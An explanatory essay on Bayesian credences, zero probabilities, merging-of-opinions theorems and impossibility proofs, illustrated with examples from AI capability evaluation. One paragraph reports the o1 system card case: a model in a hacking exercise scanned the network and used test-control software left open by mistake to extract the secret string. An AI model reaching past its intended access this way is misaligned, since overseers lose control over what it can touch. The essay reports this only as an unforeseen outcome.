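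A defender of regularity could answer that a part ought to be less probable than the whole. But Parker also constructs sets of points that don't overlap with their shifted copies, and regularity still requires some of these sets to differ in probability from their copies. A defender must then say that the laws of physics treat some places differently from others, that those laws don't determine chances, or that such events have no chances. Parker says he doesn't know whether nature has quantities exact enough for his examples. Supporters of infinitesimals can't easily use this as an objection, because they introduced infinitesimals to handle equally exact darts and endless lotteries.

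Easwaran objects that infinitesimals make distinctions finer than anything in a person's mind could support. Proofs that the hyperreals exist rely on principles such as the axiom of choice, which guarantee that certain sets exist without showing how to construct them. Easwaran assumes that physical facts determine people's credences, that real numbers can describe all those facts, and that standard set theory can prove the connection between the two without the axiom of choice. Without that axiom, however, set theory can't prove that any function turns real numbers into infinitesimals. He concludes that nothing about a person could give her one infinitesimal credence instead of another. A defender of infinitesimals can reject one of the assumptions, but Easwaran thinks the reasons for doing so must come from physics or the philosophy of mind, not just from a wish to save regularity.

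Easwaran's own solution is to keep the zero and use the list of possibilities or the conditional probabilities to distinguish "impossible" from "possible with probability zero". Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, found a case that this solution gets wrong. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random. If a single point adds any likelihood, the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 without its right-hand end should be slightly less likely than the interval from 0.8 to 0.9 with both ends. But each has probability 0.1, neither contains the other, and given that the number falls in one of them, each has probability 1/2. Easwaran's method therefore can't rank them. So neither side has a fully satisfactory solution for infinite cases.

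### A finite test with a deadline

Suppose Ada's claim is about a test of 100 questions that the model will take before the end of the year. There are 101 possible scores, and she can give each a positive probability while keeping the total at 1. She doesn't face the dart's problem, which came from having infinitely many equally likely outcomes. If she gives any score a probability of zero, she needs a reason other than the arithmetic.

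An infinitesimal credence would satisfy regularity, but it wouldn't make her any more open to evidence. As Easwaran points out, it stays infinitesimal unless the evidence had an infinitesimal probability. If a report multiplies her odds by ten, they are still below 1/n for every positive whole number n.

Very small ordinary numbers can have the same effect when time is limited. Pruss (2021) notes in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity* that people can distinguish only finitely many observations and that each one takes time. Anyone who thinks scientists should be able to confirm relativity theory before the universe runs down can't give it a prior of 10^−100. He doesn't extend this to every proposition, since nobody expects to confirm that 10^10,000 fair tosses all came up heads.

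Deadlines in AI are much shorter. Suppose a company has time for six independent tests before it decides whether to release a model, and each success would multiply the odds of a dangerous ability by ten. Six successes would bring Ben to about even odds, but someone who started at one in a billion would reach only about one in a thousand. For that decision, the company needs almost as good a reason to assign a probability of one in a billion as to assign zero.

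A continuum can still come into testing when a statistician treats the model's success rate as a number anywhere from 0 to 1. If she spreads her credence evenly over that range, a rate of exactly 0 gets probability zero, like the line on the dartboard. A rate of exactly 0 is the strongest form of "the model never succeeds", and even a million failures would leave its probability at zero. She can fix this by giving that exact value some credence of its own. If she gives it half her credence and spreads the rest evenly, n failures in a row raise its probability to (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.999 after a thousand failures.

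### What can move someone off zero

Ordinary conditioning treats the evidence as certain, but people often aren't sure what they saw. Ada might glimpse a score on a blurred screen. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a rule for such cases in 1965, which McNamara (2024), in *Learning ‘If’*, presents alongside ordinary conditioning. If a person's credence in E changes without reaching 1, her new credence in H is

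P_new(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | not-E) × P_new(not-E)

If P(H) is 0 and P(E) was strictly between 0 and 1 before the update, then P(H | E) and P(H | not-E) are both 0. The new probability of H is therefore 0 × P_new(E) + 0 × P_new(not-E) = 0. Ada can't avoid this by applying the rule to H itself because, according to *A General Theory of Conditioning*, the usual form of the rule requires a positive credence in each alternative.

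Primitive conditional probabilities allow a credence to rise from zero. In 1955 Karl Popper proposed treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The rule P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B) still holds, but when P(B) is 0 it reduces to 0 = 0, so P(A | B) can have any value from 0 to 1. Suppose Ada is certain that a model lacks an ability and that only a model with the ability could pass some test. She assigns probability zero to a pass, but she can still set her credence in the ability, given a pass, at 0.9. If the model passes, her credence in the ability rises from 0 to 0.9, so she has in effect decided beforehand which of her two certainties she would give up.

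This works only for evidence that she had also given probability zero. Ada gave the six reports of success a low probability, but not zero, since any team can make a mistake. Her probability therefore stays at 0 even on Popper's account. Easwaran doesn't think that staying at zero has to be stubborn. Either a proposition with probability zero can be evidence, and then it can raise other propositions from zero, or nobody could ever learn it, and then refusing to believe it is reasonable. Pruss's example suggests that the second half of this reply is wrong. Nobody could observe the whole of relativity theory, but instrument readings should be able to support it. The same goes for "this model can do T", which people normally learn from test reports that could be mistaken.

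The remaining way to raise a probability from zero is to abandon the prior. Lewis didn't assume that conditioning is the only reasonable way to learn, and Skyrms accepted that some changes of belief may need other rules. Real people do change their minds like this. A real person in Ada's position who watched the model do T would probably admit that she had been wrong. According to *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, misplaced certainty, meaning credence 1 in something false, comes up routinely when scientists and philosophers apply Bayesian theory.

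So real people can eventually abandon a zero, but it still causes problems. Conditioning doesn't tell them how much evidence should make them give up the prior, or what credence to adopt next, so two people could abandon zero on the same evidence and adopt very different credences. A dramatic demonstration may make them reconsider, but a series of modest reports may not, because no report changes their credence and they don't see the evidence add up. Until they give up the zero, they also act on it, perhaps by refusing to pay for another test. A zero in a risk spreadsheet is worse still, because the formula keeps returning zero until someone edits the spreadsheet.

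### Outcomes that nobody listed

Someone who has never thought of an outcome hasn't given it probability zero. Hájek distinguishes three ways in which a person's probabilities can recognize a possibility. It can be on her list of possibilities, she can assign it a probability, and that probability can be positive. Ada has the ability on her list and gives it zero. Another person might have it on her list but assign it no probability, which Hájek calls a probability gap. An outcome that a person hasn't thought of isn't on her list. If someone mentions the ability, Ada will say it's impossible, while a person who had overlooked it can give it whatever credence the evidence supports.

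OpenAI described an outcome of this kind in its 2024 system card for the model o1. In a hacking exercise, the model was supposed to exploit a flaw in a target computer and retrieve a secret string of text. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model scanned the network and found that the testers had accidentally left open the software that controlled the exercise. It used this software to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the string. A list of possible outcomes containing only "the model exploits the flaw" and "the model fails to get the string" would not have included this one.

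Statisticians and philosophers deal with such gaps by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list", and giving it some credence. The list is then complete, and no unforeseen outcome gets zero by accident. But updating the catch-all by Bayes' theorem requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if it were true, and nobody can work that out for hypotheses that nobody has stated. A person can still compare the listed hypotheses with each other, because this uses only their own likelihoods, but she can't calculate how probable any of them is overall. So when an evaluator reports a 0.99 probability that a model lacks an ability, the figure may hold only if the list of explanations was complete.

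When a newly named possibility receives some probability, the total for the old ones must fall. *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, proposes keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If two explanations had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new one receives 0.1, the old ones fall to 0.54 and 0.36.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios sometimes ought to change. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner, who was supposedly working late, go into a friend's house, and concludes that the pair are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then someone suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, because the visit has an innocent explanation.

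Ben could be in the same position. Six reports brought him to even odds that the model has the ability. If it only then occurs to him that the test questions may have leaked, the odds should move back against the ability, because a leak would explain the reports without it. Shrinking both probabilities equally to make room for a leak would wrongly keep the odds even. He has to work out what he would have concluded from the reports if he had considered leaks from the start.

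### Logical falsehoods and unchecked proofs

Supporters of regularity, such as Lindley, make an exception for contradictions, so someone who has followed Turing's proof may give probability zero to the existence of a program that correctly decides whether any program will finish running. The axioms of probability require probability 1 for every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, which no real person can manage. Easwaran's version of regularity lets a person treat some things as possible that are in fact contradictory. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi can give each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten, although nine of them are logically impossible.

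Most people who accept an impossibility proof are in a similar position, because they haven't checked it themselves. They trust the author, the reviewers or a proof-checking program, any of which might miss an error. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a proof contains a serious mistake everyone has missed, and that half of the theorems whose proofs contain such mistakes are false. Her credence that the theorem is false should then be about one in 2,000. Checking the proof herself could lower that number, but she could make a mistake too.

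## When shared evidence brings opinions together

Two people who start with different priors often expect to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when they can be certain that they will. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums it up as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". "Not too opinionated" stands for absolute continuity, a technical condition that is harder to meet than the phrase suggests.

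Philosophers care about the theorem because many Bayesians accept any priors that obey the laws of probability, and critics ask how science could then be objective. These Bayesians often answer that shared evidence eventually removes the effect of differences between priors, as Zaffora Blando explains in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Pia and Quinn watch a model attempt the same task repeatedly and see whether each attempt succeeds. Before the first attempt, each has a probability for every event that the series could settle. Some of these events depend on only a few attempts, such as "the third attempt succeeds", while others depend on the whole endless series, such as "the model never succeeds". P stands for Pia's probabilities and Q for Quinn's, and both people update by conditioning.

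The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two people give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if Pia is certain of some event that Quinn gives no chance. A distance of 0.01 means their probabilities for any event, however far in the future, differ by at most one percentage point.

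Pia's probability function P is absolutely continuous with respect to Quinn's, Q, if Pia gives probability zero to every event that Quinn does. Pia may also give probability zero to events that Quinn thinks possible, which is why Zaffora Blando describes someone in Pia's position as at least as dogmatic as the other person.

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the distance between the two people's updated forecasts of the whole future almost surely shrinks to zero as the observations accumulate. Statisticians call this merging of opinions. "Almost surely" here means with probability 1 under P, Pia's distribution, so she is certain that she and Quinn will agree in the long run, but Quinn may doubt it. For both to be certain, absolute continuity must hold in both directions, which means they give probability zero to exactly the same events.

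### Three people watching a model fail

Pia is sure that the model's success rate is exactly 0, so she gives probability 1 to an endless run of failures. Quinn gives a rate of 0 probability 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over the rates from 0 to 1. He rules out nothing that Pia thinks possible, so the theorem applies to her.

After n failures, Quinn's credence that the rate is exactly 0 is (n + 1)/(n + 2), like that of the statistician who used the same prior. He and Pia disagree most about whether the model will ever succeed. Pia gives this a probability of 0 and Quinn gives it 1/(n + 2), so the distance between them is 1/(n + 2). This distance is 1/2 before any failures and 1/100 after 98.

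If the next attempt succeeds, Quinn rules out a success rate of 0 and gives the following attempt a 2/101 chance of success, or about 2%. Pia has no defined posterior, because she gave that success a probability of zero.

Rhea, a third observer, spreads all of her credence evenly over the rates from 0 to 1 and puts no weight on exactly 0. She is therefore certain that a success will come, because a model with any rate above zero, however low, will almost surely succeed eventually. She is certain of this even though she seems the most open-minded of the three, since she favors no rate over any other. Pia is certain that no success will come, so the distance between their opinions stays at 1 however many failures they watch.

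| Failures so far | Pia and Quinn, whole future | Pia and Quinn, next attempt | Pia and Rhea, whole future | Pia and Rhea, next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 998 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 |

Quinn's case also shows why it matters whose probability "almost surely" refers to. Pia and Rhea are each certain that they will end up agreeing with Quinn, Pia because she expects nothing but failures, and Rhea because she expects a success, after which his forecasts will match hers exactly. The theorem applies to both women, but at most one of them can be right, and Quinn gives each an even chance of being right.

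QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with computer simulations, gives a less extreme example. A skeptic expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist expects about 89%, but both spread their credence over every possible bias. The coin's actual chance of heads is 65%. After 600 tosses, the distance between their opinions has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, and their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. If one person is certain that the chance is 30% and another is certain that it is 75%, the distance stays at 1 however many tosses they see.

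Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the simulated coin. The skeptic and the optimist both give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, as they do to every other exact value, so a result they both consider certain could fail for this coin. QuantEcon instead explains their convergence with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which describes how posteriors concentrate as data accumulate. Their opinions never merge with those of someone who knows the chance is exactly 65%. Their distance from that person stays at 1, for the same reason Rhea's distance from Pia does.

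### Why the likelihood ratio settles down

The usual proof tracks a likelihood ratio, Z_n, which is Pia's probability for the first n observations divided by Quinn's. If the model keeps failing, Pia's probability for the record so far is always 1. Quinn's is 3/4 after one failure and falls toward 1/2 with further failures, so Z_n rises from 1 toward 2.

By Quinn's lights, the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, because his expected value for it after the next observation is always its present value. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a quantity of this kind, if it can't go below zero, almost surely settles at some finite limit. Absolute continuity ensures that this limit, Z, correctly compares the two people's probabilities for the complete endless record. The distance between their forecasts after n observations is then

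d_n = (Quinn's expected value of |Z − Z_n|, given the data so far) / (2 × Z_n)

The top of the fraction measures how much further Quinn expects the ratio to move, and it shrinks to zero as the ratio settles. The bottom could stop the whole fraction from going to zero only if the ratio itself went to zero, and Pia assigns probability zero to data that would make that happen. She therefore assigns probability one to the fraction going to zero.

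In the example, the ratio Z_n is 2(n + 1)/(n + 2) after n failures. Quinn expects it to end at 2 if the model never succeeds and at 0 if it does. Putting those values and his credences into the formula gives 1/(n + 2), as before. If Rhea replaces Quinn, the ratio after n failures is n + 1. The proof then fails because this ratio grows without limit on the only record Pia thinks possible.

### Lasting disagreement as a series of bets

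In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) found this proof elegant but unintuitive, and wrote another to show what absolute continuity contributes. Suppose one person always gives a coin's next toss a 60% chance of heads, and another always gives it 40%. They can bet $5 on each toss at even odds, and each will expect to win an average of $1 per toss.

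Bets like this exist for any disagreement. If two people give an event probabilities p and q, with p the higher, the person with probability p can receive (2 − p − q)/(p − q) dollars from the other if the event happens and pay (p + q)/(p − q) dollars if it doesn't. Both then expect a $1 profit. If their opinions never merge, they keep finding events on which their probabilities differ by more than some fixed amount, and they can bet forever, settling each bet before making the next. Because the differences stay above that amount, the stakes are bounded, so a law of large numbers applies and each is certain that they will average a $1 profit per bet in the long run.

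One person's profit is the other's loss, so "the first person averages a $1 profit" has probability 1 for the first person and probability 0 for the second, and absolute continuity fails. A lasting disagreement about how likely things are therefore implies a disagreement about what is possible. If only some possible histories lead to lasting disagreement, the same argument applies within those histories.

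Miller and Sanchirico thought their proof made the theorem less impressive, because assuming absolute continuity comes close to assuming the agreement the theorem is meant to explain. According to Zaffora Blando, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved the converse in 1994. If a person is certain that their opinions will merge with someone else's, absolute continuity must hold, so the two conditions are equivalent.

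Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, turned the betting argument into a theorem that doesn't require the forecasters to agree on which events have probability zero. Two forecasters keep publishing forecasts of the whole future. A third person, Sceptic, starts with one unit of money for each forecaster and bets against each of them at the odds their forecasts imply. Vovk proved that Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or Sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

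Sceptic can use such a strategy against the two people who disagree about the coin. Against the person who says 60%, Sceptic makes a fair bet that multiplies the money by 5/6 after heads and by 5/4 after tails. Against the person who says 40%, Sceptic makes a fair bet with the two multipliers swapped. Each toss then multiplies the product of the two accounts by 25/24, whichever way the coin lands. After 100 tosses the product is about 59 times its starting value, so at least one account holds more than seven times its starting money. Sceptic doesn't need to know in advance which forecaster is wrong, or anything about the coin.

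### When two people agree only about the next result

The people who say 60% and 40% both give a positive probability to every finite record of heads and tails, so each has a posterior whatever the record shows. In that sense, neither is closed-minded. But they never learn from the tosses, because each is certain of a different long-run frequency.

Zaffora Blando calls the weaker condition local absolute continuity. It requires one person to give a positive probability to every finite record that the other thinks possible. The theorem also requires this for events that only an endless record could settle. Rhea and Pia differ over such an event. Rhea gives a positive probability to every finite run of failures, but zero to a run that never ends.

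Miller and Sanchirico point out that our ideas about open-mindedness come from finite cases and can mislead us here. Someone who gives equal probability to every record of ten tosses seems as open-minded as possible. But if she does the same for records of every length, her forecasts are as fixed as those of Lindley's scientist with the fair-coin model.

Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, studied less demanding kinds of agreement. Two people's opinions weakly merge if their forecasts for the next observation converge, whatever they think about the distant future. Pia's and Rhea's opinions weakly merge if the model keeps failing. After 98 failures, Rhea gives the next attempt a 1% chance of success, and Pia gives it none. But Rhea still sees a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 99 attempts, and a chance of about 99.99% in the next million.

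Weak merging is enough for someone deciding whether to let a model make one more attempt. It is much less useful to a company that will run the model a million times, and it does nothing to settle a dispute about whether the model will "never" succeed.

People can also come close to weak merging without absolute continuity. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky define "almost weak merging", in which forecasts of the near future agree at all but a shrinking share of times. They prove that it occurs under an assumption weaker than absolute continuity.

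### Consensus or polarization

Shared evidence can push two people's opinions further apart, even when both reason correctly. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts who disagree about an election in which each of two parties has two candidates. The first expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the second gives it 58%. They then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 33%. The second thinks it has picked the strongest of the four candidates and raises the estimate to 67%.

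In their more extreme example, one person gives some event a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9, and both think an unrelated coin is fair. They therefore agree on a probability of 0.5 for the claim "either the event happens and the coin lands heads, or the event doesn't happen and the coin lands tails". When they see the coin land heads, the first person's probability for the claim falls to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9. Neither started with a probability of 0 or 1 for any of these, so avoiding zeros isn't enough to prevent a limited amount of evidence from polarizing people.

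Nielsen and Stewart proved what they call the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law, which applies when evidence keeps arriving forever. Any person's probabilities split into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to a second person's and a part confined to outcomes that the second person gives probability zero. Suppose the absolutely continuous part has weight δ, and the second person gives a positive probability to every finite record that the first person thinks possible. Then the first person must give probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to polarization, in which the distance between their opinions rises to 1. The first person can't expect the distance to settle at 0.6 or to swing back and forth forever.

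Quinn and Rhea are an example of this law. Half of his credence is spread just as hers is, and he puts the other half on a rate of exactly 0, which she excludes. So δ is 1/2. If the model ever succeeds, he rules out a rate of 0 and the distance between them falls to 0 at once. If it never succeeds, the distance after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at 1/2 and reaches 0.99, almost the maximum, after 98 failures. Those failures also bring Quinn within 1/100 of Pia.

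The law also shows how much a small violation of absolute continuity matters. Vovk mentions two forecasters who agree on everything, except that each gives a probability of one in a million to an event the other gives zero. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to them. Under Nielsen and Stewart's law, if they agree on which finite records are possible, each gives a probability of 0.999999 to merging.

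### How much agreement people need to begin with

Kalai and Lehrer defended absolute continuity with a condition they called a grain of truth. A person's probabilities contain a grain of truth if they are a mixture that gives the true probabilities positive weight. Quinn's prior is such a mixture, half Pia's and half Rhea's, so both women can be certain that their opinions will merge with his. Miller and Sanchirico object that there are too many possible sets of probabilities for anyone to give every one positive weight. A person therefore has to choose a short enough list before seeing any data, and must already know a lot to be sure the truth is on it.

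Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, considered two people whose priors are drawn at random from a population. A prior about an endless series of zeros and ones is equivalent to a list of forecasts for the next digit, one for every finite record that could come before it. In one of their examples, each forecast is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, independently of the rest. Two such people have a 50% chance of disagreeing after any given record, so they almost surely disagree by 1/3 infinitely often. Miller and Sanchirico proved that, for a wide range of ways to draw priors, the probability that two people will even weakly merge is zero.

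Unlike random draws, real forecasters read many of the same papers and often use similar statistical models, and they usually make similar forecasts after seeing similar records. The result shows that much of their agreement comes from this common background, not from Bayes' rule. Miller and Sanchirico recommend studying how people form beliefs and basing assumptions about priors on that.

Nielsen and Stewart also doubt that rationality requires absolute continuity. Once there are enough possibilities, every prior gives zero to some event that another prior gives a positive probability, so it is unclear whose zeros a rational person should match. Absolute continuity also doesn't measure how strongly people disagree. It can hold between people who give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but it fails if one gives 0.000001 and the other gives 0, as Ben and Ada did.

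### Being certain of one's own success

The theorem describes what people expect to happen, and they could be wrong. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, makes this objection to a related theorem, under which Bayesians are certain that their credences will converge to the truth about any question that the full data would settle. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Belot imagines a person who sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it spells out a rational number. It does if the digits eventually repeat the same block forever. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, further digits could still persuade her of either answer. An opponent could then show her a repeating pattern until she leaned toward yes, break the pattern until she leaned toward no, and keep alternating forever so that her credence never settled.

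Belot argues that the sequences on which a Bayesian learner fails are typical in a topological sense. The sequences on which she succeeds form a "meagre" set, made up of countably many pieces. Each piece is full of gaps, meaning that any finite run of digits can be extended so that no sequence in the piece begins with the extended run. Yet the learner gives probability zero to failing, and Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance mandatory.

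A Bayesian can reply that "typical" in this sense doesn't mean probable. The set of sequences in which the frequency of heads settles at one half is also meagre, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. *Pride and Probability* (2024) narrows Belot's objection by showing that convergence is typical, even in his sense, for several natural classes of problem, although every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

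These replies defend people who are certain they will reach the truth, but that certainty still isn't evidence that they will. Being certain of future agreement isn't evidence of it either. Pia and Rhea are both certain they will agree with Quinn entirely because of their priors.

### Agreeing on the data but not on what they mean

Merging concerns forecasts of observations, but people often want to know what caused them. After the same six reports of success, Cleo believed that the model could do task T, while Ben believed that the test questions had leaked. If ability and a leak would produce the same reports, both of them expect later teams to report success too. Their forecasts of future reports can merge completely while they still disagree about whether the model can do T.

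Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied how little uncertainty it takes to keep people who see the same evidence from agreeing. In their model, two people watch an endless series of signals to work out which of two states of the world produced it. If both know how often each signal occurs in each state, they eventually learn the state and agree. If they are uncertain about those frequencies, they still learn how often each signal appears in the long run, but they may disagree about which state that indicates.

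Suppose a model's pass rate on a test settles at 70%. One person thinks a model that can reason about new problems is three times as likely to get this rate as a model that only recalls similar ones. Another person thinks the reverse. If both start at even odds, the first ends up 75% confident that the model can reason about new problems, and the second 25%. A million more questions of the same kind would measure the pass rate more precisely but wouldn't change either person's confidence.

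Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how to interpret signals can be enough to cause disagreement. Two people can each be nearly certain of learning the true state and also nearly certain that their final beliefs will differ substantially, because each expects the other to misread the signals. Agreement can break down if signal frequencies become improbable only slowly as they get further from the expected one, but not if they become improbable fast enough, as in a normal distribution.

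The two people's beliefs may also converge for a long time before they diverge. Early on, they use the data for coarse comparisons, which they interpret in nearly the same way, but they later disagree about finer details. Growing agreement therefore may not last.

Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption with examples in which more of the same evidence eventually weakens the conclusion it usually supports. Traces of nuclear material at three sites would suggest a secret weapons program. If inspectors found traces everywhere in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments.

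Observers can also disagree about what they have observed. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Opinions still merge if the experience leads everyone to the same new probabilities for the evidence, but they can fail to merge if those probabilities depend partly on each person's prior beliefs. Such dependence is common when two people watch the same impressive but ambiguous demonstration of a model.

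### Two people watching AI progress

Suppose Ben and Cleo follow AI research for years, both update correctly, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Each can then be certain that their forecasts of future results will merge, but they can't use the theorem to work out when. Vovk calls this a big disadvantage of his own version too, and says much more precise results exist for forecasts of the next observation alone.

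In QuantEcon's coin example, the distance after n tosses is roughly 5.85 divided by the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000. Opinions can take even longer to converge when successes are rare. QuantEcon ran 80 more simulations, drawing each coin's bias from the skeptic's own prior so that the theorem applied. After 2,000 tosses, the distance was still 0.30 or more in about a third of them. In the five slowest, the coin landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, and the optimist had considered such low rates so unlikely that overcoming this prior took many tosses. An optimist about AI would be equally slow to accept that a model almost never succeeds.

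A benchmark can supply thousands of observations in an afternoon, but all of one model. If Ben and Cleo disagree about whether any AI will ever do T, they also need evidence about how later models will differ, and each new generation may add only one or two observations of that. They could both reason well and still disagree when a company has to decide what to build or release.

The theorem also assumes that Ben and Cleo see the same data. In practice Cleo may read mostly about successes and Ben mostly about failures, and a developer's staff may see test results that neither of them can. The economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about people with different private information, but it requires them to start from the same prior. Ben and Cleo have different priors and different information, so neither theorem covers them. They can move closer to Blackwell and Dubins's conditions by sharing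 complete records of attempts, including unpublished failures.

Before the next test, people who disagree about whether a model can do task T can each write down how probable a pass would be if the model could do T and how probable it would be if it couldn't. If they give similar numbers, independent repetitions of the test will gradually bring their credences about the model together. If their numbers differ widely, they disagree about the test as well as the model, and repeating the test may not bring them closer.

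## What impossibility proofs about AI exclude

Two people who interpret a test differently may still disagree after a thousand repetitions. A mathematical proof seems to avoid this disagreement because it doesn't depend on test results. If Ada could prove that no program can do task T, she would be justified in giving success a probability of zero, and the six reports of success would have to be mistaken. Several authors have offered proofs about AI, some to show that machines can't match people and others to show that nobody can guarantee an AI's safety.

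A theorem applies only to things that fit its definitions and premises. An impossibility argument about AI must therefore also show that the machines people build fit them. Most of the disputes are about this step, which can go wrong in four ways.

| Gap | What the theorem shows | What people conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized premises | A simplified machine or mind has a limit | Real ones have the same limit |
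| Worst case and typical case | Some cases are too hard | The case that matters is too hard |
| General and particular methods | No single method works for every system | No method works for this system |
| Exact and approximate success | Nothing achieves perfection | Nothing comes close |

### Perceptrons and complex systems

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture. It has many detectors, each covering part of the picture. The network adds up their weighted outputs and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) proves that no choice of weights lets the network determine whether the number of black squares is odd in every picture, unless at least one detector covers all the squares.

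A network with more layers does not have this limit. Its early layers can work out whether each pair of squares contains an odd number of black ones, and later layers can combine those answers two at a time until one unit has the answer for the whole picture. No unit needs more than a few inputs. Minsky and Papert had considered extending their work to multilayer networks, but instead of a theorem they offered "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". That judgment was wrong, and O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". An online comment under the name marvin minsky correctly says that back-propagation, now the standard way to train multilayer networks, refuted none of the book's theorems, since almost all of them concern whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them.

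In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human mind, which is a complex system, and that no mathematics can model such systems well enough for a computer to emulate them. This argument about the limits of mathematics is not a theorem, and its first premise is doubtful, since chess programs beat world champions without emulating their brains. The philosopher William Rapaport replied in 2024 that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that emulation is impractical with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary.

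### Two conclusions from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. If a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and is strong enough for simple arithmetic, there are true statements of arithmetic that it cannot prove. Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is true because that is what it states.

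The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. He reasoned that a machine that follows rules corresponds to a formal system, so there is a sentence, called its Gödel sentence, that it can't produce as true. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so, he argued, the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't outdone all machines. Lucas answered that he only has to find fault with whichever machine his opponent proposes. He later called his argument "a schema for constructing a disproof", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. The physicist Roger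 Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

The weak step is the claim that the person can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must know that the machine is consistent. Lucas admits that "there is no absolute proof of this". The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this objection in 1960, and it is especially strong against a machine complicated enough to imitate a person. Watching such a machine behave sensibly for a while doesn't show that it will never contradict itself.

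Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion, which still stands. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that it concerns what an idealized human mind could prove in principle. Either no machine can match this mind's mathematical output, or there are mathematical truths that even this mind can't prove. If the mind proves only truths and some machine matches its output exactly, then the machine also proves only truths and is therefore consistent. By Gödel's theorem, there is a truth the machine can't prove, and the mind can't prove it either because the two have the same output.

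The argument's premise and conclusion are both about the same idealized mind, so it doesn't need a step to real people or real computers. Koellner sets out a formal system in which this "either-or" is provable. He also explains that, by results of William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, Lucas's stronger conclusion can't be derived in that system, although its axioms seem to include everything Lucas and his allies assumed. Penrose offered a different argument in 1994. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) shows that it needs a notion of truth that can apply to statements about truth itself, and such notions easily produce paradoxes.

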